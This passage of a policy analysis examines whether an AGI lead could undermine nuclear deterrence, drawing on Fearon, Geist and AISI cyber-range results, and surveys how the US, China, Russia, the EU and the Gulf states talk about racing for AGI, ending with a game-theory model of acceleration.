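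### Why Fearon thinks such an attack would fail

An attacker would have to know these probabilities before acting on them, and Fearon doubts it could. A disarming strike involves thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people that all have to work at nearly the same moment. Engineers trust complicated systems such as air traffic control because they run every day and their faults get corrected, but nobody can rehearse the destruction of another country's nuclear forces. AGI might build better simulations, but its owner would have no good way to tell whether their forecasts were more accurate or badly misleading.

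A cyberattack would also be hard to rehearse. Winter-Levy points out that testing malicious software on a rival's real command network could look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to practise on a model of the network, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the network's closely guarded design.

Fearon next argues that the defender would respond, and that many of the responses are cheap. It can build decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, and move its forces by coin toss, whose outcome even an AGI could not predict from the information it had. The defender does not need AGI to do this. Lalwani's examples for mobile missiles include dummy vehicles and netting over roads.

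Fearon applies the same reasoning to missile defence. Attackers can use missiles that change course in flight, or launch more missiles than the defence can intercept. A perfect missile defence would also push rivals towards other means of delivery. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences. Disabling a command network would only work temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim repaired the network.

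If this is right, the winner of the AGI race could neither safely invade a nuclear power nor extort much from it. The nuclear power would answer threats over its vital interests by threatening nuclear escalation, however rich the winner had become. Fearon concludes that fear of a rival getting AGI first does not justify a frantic arms race or an attack. He worries more about AGI helping small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

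He makes one large exception, for an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's officers and leaders. He has no answer to that, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems. He compares this style of debate to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. The complaint is fair because no policy can protect against an imaginary power with no limits, but it leaves open how close a real system might come to that power.

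The point about testing is the strongest part of his argument because it applies however capable the machine is, though it does depend on leaders recognising how little they know. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Most presidents today would probably doubt it, but one who had relied on such a system for years and seldom seen it make a mistake might believe it.

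### Geist on the limits of seeing everything

Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who has studied in more detail the problem of finding nuclear weapons. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that, within the first quarter of the 21st century, it would be possible to track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. That period has ended, and no armed force can do this. Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) argues that such predictions fail for reasons that better computers will not remove.

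Lin (2025) explains two of those reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book. Some of the data is false, because sensors break and enemies plant lies. An analyst needs a theory to decide which data to ignore, and the data itself cannot supply one. Collecting more data does not help if the enemy has corrupted that as well.

The other reason is that telling real launchers from decoys may take too much computation. Suppose satellites detect 40 vehicles, each of which could be either. That allows about a trillion combinations, and each additional vehicle doubles the number. More sensors rule out some combinations, but the computer also has to reconcile every new reading with all the others. In the worst case, the work grows faster than anyone can add computing power, and the answer would come too late to use.

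Lin accepts this result but notes that it applies to the worst case. Typical cases may be much easier, and a computer can often find a nearly optimal answer with far less work. These qualifications matter in ordinary battles, where finding nine in ten of the enemy's tanks is very useful. They matter much less for a splendid first strike, because an attacker that needs 99.98 per cent cannot settle for nearly all, and the defender will try to make the case hard. Winter-Levy, who largely agrees with Geist, says he might not call the problem computationally impossible.

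Geist also expects AI to help the side that hides. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view of AI as a "fog of war machine", which produces deception and confusion, with the more familiar fear that AI will let attackers see everything. The hider has an advantage because, as Lin explains, it knows its own forces better than the attacker and can test decoys against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will meet.

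History gives this view some support. When radar exposed bombers, their operators learned to jam it and to fly low. When states built defences against ballistic missiles, their rivals added decoys and more warheads. But the side trying to hide its weapons can fall behind for years. According to Winter-Levy, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because the Soviet navy was slow to adapt. This advantage never came close to allowing a splendid first strike.

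### What AI has done in cyber tests

There is at least some direct evidence of what AI can do in cyberspace. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out an entire attack without help.

One range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it when AISI first tried, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provided little evidence about its skill with industrial controls. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The same version completed another range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

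Later models have improved further. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation the security company carried out with OpenAI, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 34.

These results are impressive, but they are still far from showing that a model could carry out a disarming strike. AISI's ranges simulate small company networks, and the model starts with access to the network. Nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. In an attack on nuclear command, an early alarm could trigger the retaliation the attacker was trying to prevent.

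Reliability is another difference. A criminal who succeeds 60 per cent of the time can try again after a failure. But an attacker who had to disable five separate communication channels at once, with a 60 per cent chance of disabling each, would succeed only about 8 per cent of the time if the channels failed independently. A flaw common to all five would raise that chance considerably, so nuclear powers run different software on their backup systems.

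It is harder to judge how quickly AI is approaching the ability to compromise nuclear command networks. AISI estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. That trend is weak evidence of how AI would perform against networks that are partly offline and that no outsider has examined. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems first.

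The "splendid first cyber strike" in Mitre's Senate testimony is more modest than its name implies, since it would only prevent the victim from retaliating with a cyberattack of its own. The victim could still have all its nuclear missiles. The more successful the cyberattack, the more the victim's leaders might feel that nuclear weapons were their only remaining way to respond.

### If the defender is too slow or too poor

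Fearon's and Geist's arguments both depend on the defender responding in time. Winter-Levy therefore compares how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage with how quickly the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes faster, the threatened state is vulnerable until it adapts. A rival would notice new missile defences or thousands of underwater sensors while they were being built, and would have years to react. But it might notice nothing if the United States became much better at interpreting data it already collects.

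The attacker would face some delays too. Armed forces have to test a new capability, rewrite their plans and persuade political leaders to use it, which usually takes much longer than the technical breakthrough. Leaders may also hold back, as the United States did when it alone had nuclear weapons.

Pimpale (2026), by contrast, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the obstacles to a disarming strike have always had more to do with cost than with feasibility, and that an AI lead could make them cheap to overcome for one side only. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defence loses any spending contest. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the defence would win.

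This example requires a larger fall in costs than Pimpale predicts. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million and only make the contest even. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three if AI did all of that work for free. Pimpale expects further savings because the price of bought-in parts also includes a lot of engineering, but the tenfold figure is still a forecast.

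A very rich leader might not need missile defences to be cheaper than the missiles they stop. With a hundred times its rival's income, it could easily outspend the rival ten to one. Diffusion and decoys would still help the rival, as would means of delivery that missile defences do not cover, which Pimpale leaves out. But Fearon's argument is weakest when the leader is very rich and the rival's arsenal is small, which gives a threatened state a good reason to build more weapons.

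The number of surviving warheads needed to deter an attacker is a political question. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute among nuclear strategists over it. Most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal is pointless, since the other 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. US policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. In the calculation with 600 warheads, where each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, a strike almost never destroys them all, but it leaves ten or fewer about 96 per cent of the time. A leader who expected to be attacked anyway might be tempted to launch such a strike.

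### When a state expects to lose its deterrent

States can lose confidence in their nuclear forces even when those forces remain secure. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, describes a state that thinks a rival will soon have AI able to neutralise its nuclear weapons. He argues that even with incomplete information, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming, and that this preventive motive would exist whether or not the AI worked. He adds that the Cold War rivals had many years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build channels of communication, whereas AI could change the situation in weeks or months.

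Fearon thinks a planned attack of this kind is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in a crisis that has already begun. He recommends that states make their second-strike forces more robust, but admits that this has dangers. Winter-Levy points out that missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and that a government that fears for its command network may let junior officers decide whether to launch. These steps make retaliation more certain, but they also make an accidental war more likely.

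Horowitz (2026) tentatively argues that nuclear states that are confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. If so, a state that threatens a rival's deterrent may push the rival into automating decisions that both would prefer people to make.

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes much further, describing AGI as a contest in which mutually assured destruction no longer deters anyone because the winner takes everything. On this view, states would accept a high risk of catastrophe because certain defeat and the loss of their sovereignty would seem worse. The essay is more convincing about how frightened leaders might think than about the position they would be in. Its reasoning depends on the loser being unable to protect itself, which Fearon disputes. A China that came second and kept several hundred usable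 warheads would be poorer and weaker than it had hoped, but it would not be at America's mercy.

### What the winner could take without disarming anyone

The risk of nuclear war protects the loser of a race to AGI only when the stakes are high. A state can credibly risk nuclear war over its capital or the survival of its government, but hardly over its share of the market for medicines. The winner could therefore take much that its rival valued, including export markets, influence over smaller countries and the power to set technical standards.

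Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize land of marginal value, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Taiwan is a harder case, because both Washington and Beijing care about it and neither can be sure how much risk the other would accept. Countries without nuclear weapons would be in a worse position still, because they would depend on a nuclear ally's promise to fight for them. The ally would face greater losses in keeping that promise if the enemy had AGI.

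Winter-Levy doubts that economic pressure, propaganda and cyberattacks could replace military force against a nuclear power. He calls their record in coercing such states "extremely mixed", and says even that is generous. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still can't make it give up anything it considers vital. This is good evidence that greater wealth isn't enough to coerce a nuclear state, but weaker evidence about AGI, because North Korea protects itself partly by staying isolated, which a large trading country could not do without enormous losses.

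Slow pressure is the hardest case for nuclear deterrence. A rival might lose its best companies one year, control of its communications the next, and its citizens' trust over a decade, without any single loss justifying a nuclear threat. Fearon doubts that AGI could persuade a whole population of one view, but he expects it to spread distrust and division, which missiles cannot protect against.

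## What the United States, China and other powers say about being first

Leaders may act on the belief that AGI would be decisive, even if Fearon is right that it could not be decisive against a nuclear power. In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller distinguishes strategic reality from strategic perception. He argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers believe about how close AGI is and what it would do than on whether those beliefs are true.

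The belief also takes several forms. Mueller lists four capabilities that advocates expect AGI to provide: military and cyber power that other states cannot defend against, a shield against even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. A government that expects only the growth has good reason to invest, but little reason to fear becoming defenceless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about the stronger expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and enduring advantage.

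Evidence about which governments believe being first matters comes from what they say, how they spend money and organise themselves, and what they do when being first conflicts with another goal. Statements are the weakest evidence, because an official may exaggerate a race to win a budget or play it down to calm a rival. Spending is better evidence, though a government may fund data centres only for economic growth. Conduct is the hardest to fake, but it often results from several ministries with different aims.

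### The Manhattan Project proposal

In November 2024 the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (*Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*, 2024). Leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies would get multiyear government contracts, and the Pentagon would also have a role, MeriTalk reported. Companies would therefore do most of the work, whereas the US Army ran the original Manhattan Project and owned its factories.

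The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second half of that definition is close to what most people call superintelligence. A programme that built such systems would have gone well beyond what many companies would call AGI.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Ding and Horowitz would largely agree, because he was talking about exploiting a technology. The commission, however, recommended acquiring one, and critics immediately complained that it had offered little evidence that China was racing to do the same.

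Two commissioners were still promoting the idea when Axios (2025) interviewed them in February 2025, but Congress had not funded the programme by the time the commission reported again that November. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a proposal to merge the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions. According to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, the second priority was in a classified annex and concerned the race in advanced technologies, including AI. Publicly, however, the commission now spoke of an irreversible first-mover advantage in quantum computing, where it wanted the United States to lead by 2030.

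During 2026 the commission's work on AI turned to how China uses the technology. In March it published a study of Chinese open-weight models, which Habertürk's *Çin açık kaynak yapay zekada ABD’yi geride bırakıyor!* summarises. The commission described a self-reinforcing loop, much like Sytsma's development flywheel, that draws its data from factories and logistics. Its vice-chairman, Michael Kuiken, said China was ahead in deploying "embodied" AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and that this lead would compound. An August brief, reported in Qazinform's *How China’s data strategy could reshape the AI race*, examined China's efforts to turn industrial data into an asset that companies can value and trade.

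The commission published its next annual report, with 30 recommendations, on 18 November 2026, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The topics listed for the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include the "AI tech stack", which covers everything from chips to applications. The commission, which made the most famous official call for an AGI race, now spends much of its public effort on chips, data and adoption. It still believes that leads can compound, but it expects more of this to happen through the economy and less through a single breakthrough.

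### What winning means in Washington

Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre's article on the subject, published in *Foreign Affairs* in July 2025, helps to sort out American policy because officials use one word, "race", for several contests. Jackson lists the five they identified:

1. to develop AGI;
2. to adopt AI at scale across the national economy;
3. to establish and dominate the global AI ecosystem, so that other countries build on one's own technology;
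4. to apply AI to military and intelligence work;
5. to avoid a race to the bottom on safety that ends in a large disaster.

Only the first has anything like a finishing line. The next three are contests for market share, productivity and military skill, in which a country can be ahead one year and behind a few years later. Both countries can win or lose the fifth together.

Later the same month, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, which it compares to the space race. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This is the third of Kahl and Mitre's races. Most of the plan's measures fit the second, third or fourth race: faster permits for data centres, wider use of AI in government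 and the armed forces, support for open-weight models, and the export of complete packages of American chips, models and applications to allies. None of these measures depends on AGI being close or on the first AGI being decisive.

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, rejected the prediction that a leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He wrote that the leading models were instead clustering around similar performance. Vice President Vance had sounded more worried a few months earlier. Asked about pausing AI development, he said that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. The two statements are compatible, since a country could become dependent on a rival's technology without any sudden leap, but they would still leave a foreign analyst unsure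 what the administration expects.

The administration's vocabulary adds to the uncertainty, because by late 2026 it was using "super intelligence" for AI in general. Lawyers describing that year's export rules used "Super Intelligence semiconductors" for chips that companies already use to train and run ordinary models. An intelligence service that searched American documents for the term would greatly overestimate how many officials expect AI to surpass human intelligence.

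In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate at the White House, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest up to $500 billion of private money in data centres over four years. That July the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small sum by its standards. In November Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme to connect the computers and data of the national laboratories into an AI platform for science. In the order he compared the mission with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose is to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials, not to acquire AGI.

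Congress did take one step aimed at AGI by name. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, with AGI in its remit. The choice of a committee suggests that Congress takes the possibility of AGI seriously but does not yet believe in it enough to fund it.

Mueller adds that the government plays a fairly small part in this debate. Companies and individuals have strong reasons to call AGI transformative, because doing so attracts investment, and rivals listen to them as well as to the government. The most emphatic American claims that AGI is near, and that the country must have it first, have come from people who were raising money to build it.

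### Chip controls as a way to keep a lead

Export controls show American officials' priorities more clearly. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States could no longer be satisfied with staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, and that it had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. On 7 October the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. A year later BIS extended the controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which also covered chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first limits.

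The argument for restricting chips is that they are harder to copy than software, so the restrictions hold a follower back even when methods and models leak. That matters most if AI will do research that produces better AI, which then speeds up the research. But the controls also make sense if AI is only a valuable ordinary technology, so an official's support for them doesn't alone show which of the two that official expects.

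Chinese companies got round the controls by renting chips in other countries. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast episode from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses. Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and Patel said much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. The Biden administration responded that month with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many chips most of them could buy. Another guest, Jimmy Goodrich, said the rule was meant to keep AI leadership in the United States and stop the diversion of chips to China.

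The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and then loosened the controls on China itself. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there in return for a quarter of the revenue. In January, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse such exports and began to judge them case by case. The conditions include that a seller's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and that the seller must show the exports will not reduce supply to Americans.

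A cap of this kind preserves a lead by allowing Chinese customers one H200 for every two that American customers receive. Chinese customers still cannot buy the newest chips. Supporters of the sales also argued that Chinese developers who depend on Nvidia will be slower to build an alternative around Huawei. This strategy is reasonable for a long commercial rivalry, but it is hard to reconcile with a belief that the first AGI will decide the contest within a few years, because the government would be letting its rival buy the scarcest input in return for a 25 per cent commission.

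The policy tightened again on 16 November 2026, when BIS released a rule, effective three days later, that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed work on the rule, and its main target is Chinese companies renting American computing power in third countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply to chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to such a customer.

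The rule's limit is low, equal to the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to a calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 chips of similar power, so the rule applies to a cluster little more than a third as large. An attempt at AGI would presumably need far more computing power. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social networks, which suggests BIS wants to restrict Chinese AI development broadly while sparing routine business. BIS will also consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains.

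The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the export of model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Officials convinced that a finished AGI would be the most valuable object in the world might have kept and improved that control. Its abolition is only modest evidence of what they believe, because nobody had enforced the control and a licensing rule would not prevent theft.

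The USCC's annual report came out two days later. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), relaying CNBC, says the commission found that the Chinese armed forces were actively seeking Nvidia's best chips, and attributed most of China's shortage of computing power to American controls. A year earlier, the commission had proposed that the United States rent out controlled chips through the cloud instead of selling them, because a cloud provider can monitor its customers and cut off their access. The November rule follows the same logic, but under it the provider's location also matters.

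### What Chinese documents ask for

China's leaders talked about being first in AI well before the current debate in Washington. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan that calls in its opening lines for China to build a "first-mover advantage". The plan set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The following year Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that developing AI faster was an important way to gain the initiative in global technological competition.

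However, the plan measured success largely in industrial terms. Its targets for 2030 were core AI industries worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth ten times as much. It does not describe a point after which others can no longer catch the leader.

China's leaders first used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* publicly in April 2023, when a Politburo meeting called for attention to it, to the innovation around it and to preventing its risks. The phrase is the standard Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as the large language models that had attracted wide attention since ChatGPT's release five months earlier. A month later, the city of Beijing published measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng* that covered computing power, training data and applications of large models. Readers who translate the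 phrase as AGI see these documents as evidence of a state programme to build it, while others see them as a government's response to chatbots.

China's main current AI policy is the "AI Plus" guidelines, which the State Council issued in August 2025. They aim to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. They call for new kinds of intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035, China is supposed to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". The guidelines do not explain how to measure penetration, so the percentages are better read as instructions to local governments to act than as forecasts.

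The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues in this direction. The recommendations behind it, which the party's Central Committee adopted in October 2025, call for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. They list quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI among future sources of growth, but not AGI. Their most urgent language is about what China lacks, and they call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies.

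Xi's statements combine ambition with an insistence on control. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for self-reliance in AI and a strong focus on applications, and warned of unprecedented risks. In 2023 he announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, under which AI must always remain under human control. In November 2024 he and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. A leader who insists on control may fear losing power to a machine. Such a leader could still want to build the machine first, but would be less likely to take whatever risks winning required.

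The leaders of China's best laboratories speak much more like their American counterparts. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in interviews in 2023 and 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective. In September he said that AGI was certain to arrive and would be only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. By then Alibaba had promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

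### Sprint or marathon

American analysts disagree sharply about how much China wants AGI. Ding, whose two-race image Jackson borrows, distinguishes the sprint to build a sufficiently advanced AI from the marathon of spreading it through the economy. Some analysts think Beijing is running the marathon and sees the sprint as an American obsession. Others think it wants AGI as much as Washington does and finds it convenient not to say so.

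The case that China is treating AI as a marathon begins with its policy documents, whose targets nearly all concern the use of AI. China's leaders have also acted as though reaching the frontier quickly was not their first priority. In 2025 regulators told large Chinese technology companies to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for them, apparently to create demand for domestic chips. The Nvidia chip was weaker than those American companies could buy, but a government that put speed first would have let its companies buy it. The national AI investment fund set up that January had about 60 billion yuan, roughly $8 billion, which is little for a project that a government believes the country's survival depends on. In July Xi publicly questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

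Chinese companies give away the weights of some of their best models, which supports the same conclusion. In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that this practice was a deliberate state strategy. It says Beijing wants other countries to depend on Chinese models and has already begun to make money from that dependence. The chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks before Congress paid to remove it. The committee is hostile to Beijing and also claims that much of China's progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. Yet the aim it attributes to China is to win customers, which is the third of Kahl and Mitre's races, and publishing models is not a way to win the first.

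The opposing view is that China emphasises applications, efficiency and sharing because it is short of chips, whatever it would prefer, and that Beijing's priorities could change quickly if the shortage ended. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. He said American companies had vastly more computing power and could devote much of it to research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers.

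The 2017 plan already measured success by the size of industries, five years before the chip controls, so the interest in applications is not merely a response to a shortage of chips. But the plan also predates the models that made AGI seem near, so it cannot show what the leadership would choose now if it had plenty of chips.

If Xi thought that the first AGI would decide the rivalry, he would have strong reason to hide that belief, both to avoid alarming Washington and to gain time. The absence of AGI from China's published plans is therefore weaker evidence that he doesn't believe this than it first seems. It is still some evidence, because Chinese officials learn what to do from published plans, and a national effort that nobody mentions is hard to organise. A secret project could start small, but one large enough to win would need so many chips and engineers, and so much electricity,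 that foreign governments could probably notice.

A third reading is that China's deployment of AI in industry is also part of its pursuit of general intelligence. William Hannas and colleagues at CSET argue that some Chinese researchers and officials see a route to general intelligence through machines that learn by acting in the world, and do not want to rely only on ever larger language models. Robots in factories would then be both an application of AI and a means of improving it. The five-year plan's emphasis on embodied AI fits this reading, as does the loop that the USCC described in March. But both also fit a government that only wants more productive factories, and no official document shows that the leadership has chosen between these aims.

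Mueller describes a strategy that would suit Beijing under several of these readings. China could be a fast follower, content to let the Americans reach AGI first because it expects to make better use of the technology. It would then have no wish to disrupt American laboratories, but it would very much want to spy on them. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. The strategy would seem safe to someone who thinks leads are temporary, but reckless if they expect the first AGI to be decisive. It fits what Beijing has published, funded and allowed its companies to give away better than the other readings do.

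### States that cannot come first

Vladimir Putin made the most quoted statement on the subject in September 2017, when he told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. People seldom quote his next remarks, that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it became the leader. Russia has not come close to leading. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, develops the country's best-known models, while sanctions limit access to chips and many programmers have emigrated since the invasion of Ukraine. At the end of 2024 Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI. Russia also continues to develop nuclear weapons such as Poseidon that no missile shield would stop. Finding a stronger partner and keeping the means of retaliation are sensible choices for a state that believes in the prize but cannot win it.

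Leaders in the European Union speak of AI as a race that Europe can still join. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that leadership was still up for grabs. She announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, mostly from private investors, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", large data centres for training models. That May she said she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, a bolder forecast than most heads of large institutions have made. Yet the Union's policies focus on adoption by industry, regulation and reducing dependence on American suppliers, and do not treat that prospect as an emergency. These priorities fit an expectation that several powers will have advanced AI, and a wish to be able to choose between them.

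The Gulf states aim to use their money and energy to host AI data centres and so become necessary to whoever wins the race. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that is eventually supposed to use five gigawatts of power, with OpenAI among its first tenants. Saudi Arabia founded a national AI company, Humain, in the same week. This strategy works only as long as the United States is willing to supply the chips. The American rule of November 2026 imposed a new licence requirement on advanced chips going to the Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only entities approved in advance.

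### How much each government believes

A government that was sure the first AGI would be decisive would probably hide its best models, guard its laboratories like weapons plants and refuse to sell its rival useful chips. It might also take control of the companies. The United States has done none of these things consistently. Some of its officials and advisers clearly believe the first AGI would be decisive, and the USCC made a formal recommendation based on that belief. But the presidency has mostly described a contest for markets and standards, and its chip policy has swung between denying China hardware and selling it at a profit. The record suggests that Washington is confident that leading in AI is important but divided over whether the first AGI would end the contest.

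The public record shows that China's leadership considers AI central to national power, fears dependence on foreign chips and wants AI in every industry. It does not show that Xi or the Politburo expect a decisive advantage from building AGI first, and several of their choices would be hard to explain if they did. Outsiders can only guess at their private views, and the guess that they are in a desperate sprint for AGI has the least support. Putin's statements come closest to expressing a belief that being first would be decisive, but Russia is the least able to act on that belief. Neither the Europeans nor the Gulf states behave as though the outcome of the race will be final.

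Officials in each capital may not see their rivals this way. An analyst in Beijing could argue that America was racing for a decisive weapon by quoting the commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project, the president's comparison of the Genesis Mission with the Manhattan Project, and a vice-president's fear of enslavement. An analyst in Washington could make a similar case about China by quoting the Politburo's sentence on AGI and Eddie Wu's promise of superintelligence. All the quotations would be genuine, but either selection would give a misleading picture of the other government.

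## Why both sides may speed up when both would prefer to wait

Even if officials in Washington and Beijing each knew that the other would rather develop AGI slowly, they might still race, because a country that slows down alone could end up worst off. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show when this fear is justified.

Most of the debate is about whether the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game (also called a trust dilemma or coordination game). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had waited. In an assurance game, each side prefers to wait if its rival waits and to race if its rival races. Good evidence that the rival is waiting is therefore enough to persuade a country to wait in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's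 dilemma, where each side would break a promise to wait even if it were certain the other would keep it.

### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a deliberately simple model in which two countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50 per cent chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the cautious country’s chance, x, is less than 50 per cent.

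Acceleration also has a cost, c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. Both countries pay it in full if either accelerates, and it does not rise if the other joins in. Each country's expected payoffs are therefore:

| The country's choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

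If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Coming first instead of second is worth A − B. The country therefore gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the rival accelerates, accelerating too raises a side's chance of coming first from x to 0.5, which is worth exactly as much as the gain from accelerating when the rival waits. But c no longer affects the choice, because the rival has already imposed it on both sides. In this model, a side always does better by accelerating if its rival does.

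Suppose, for example, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16 before subtracting c. The table gives one country's expected payoff in each situation, for two values of c and for a higher value of B.

| | Both at baseline | It accelerates alone | It stays at baseline alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 20, c = 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| B = 20, c = 20 | 60 | 56 | 24 | 40 |
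| B = 60, c = 10 | 80 | 78 | 62 | 70 |

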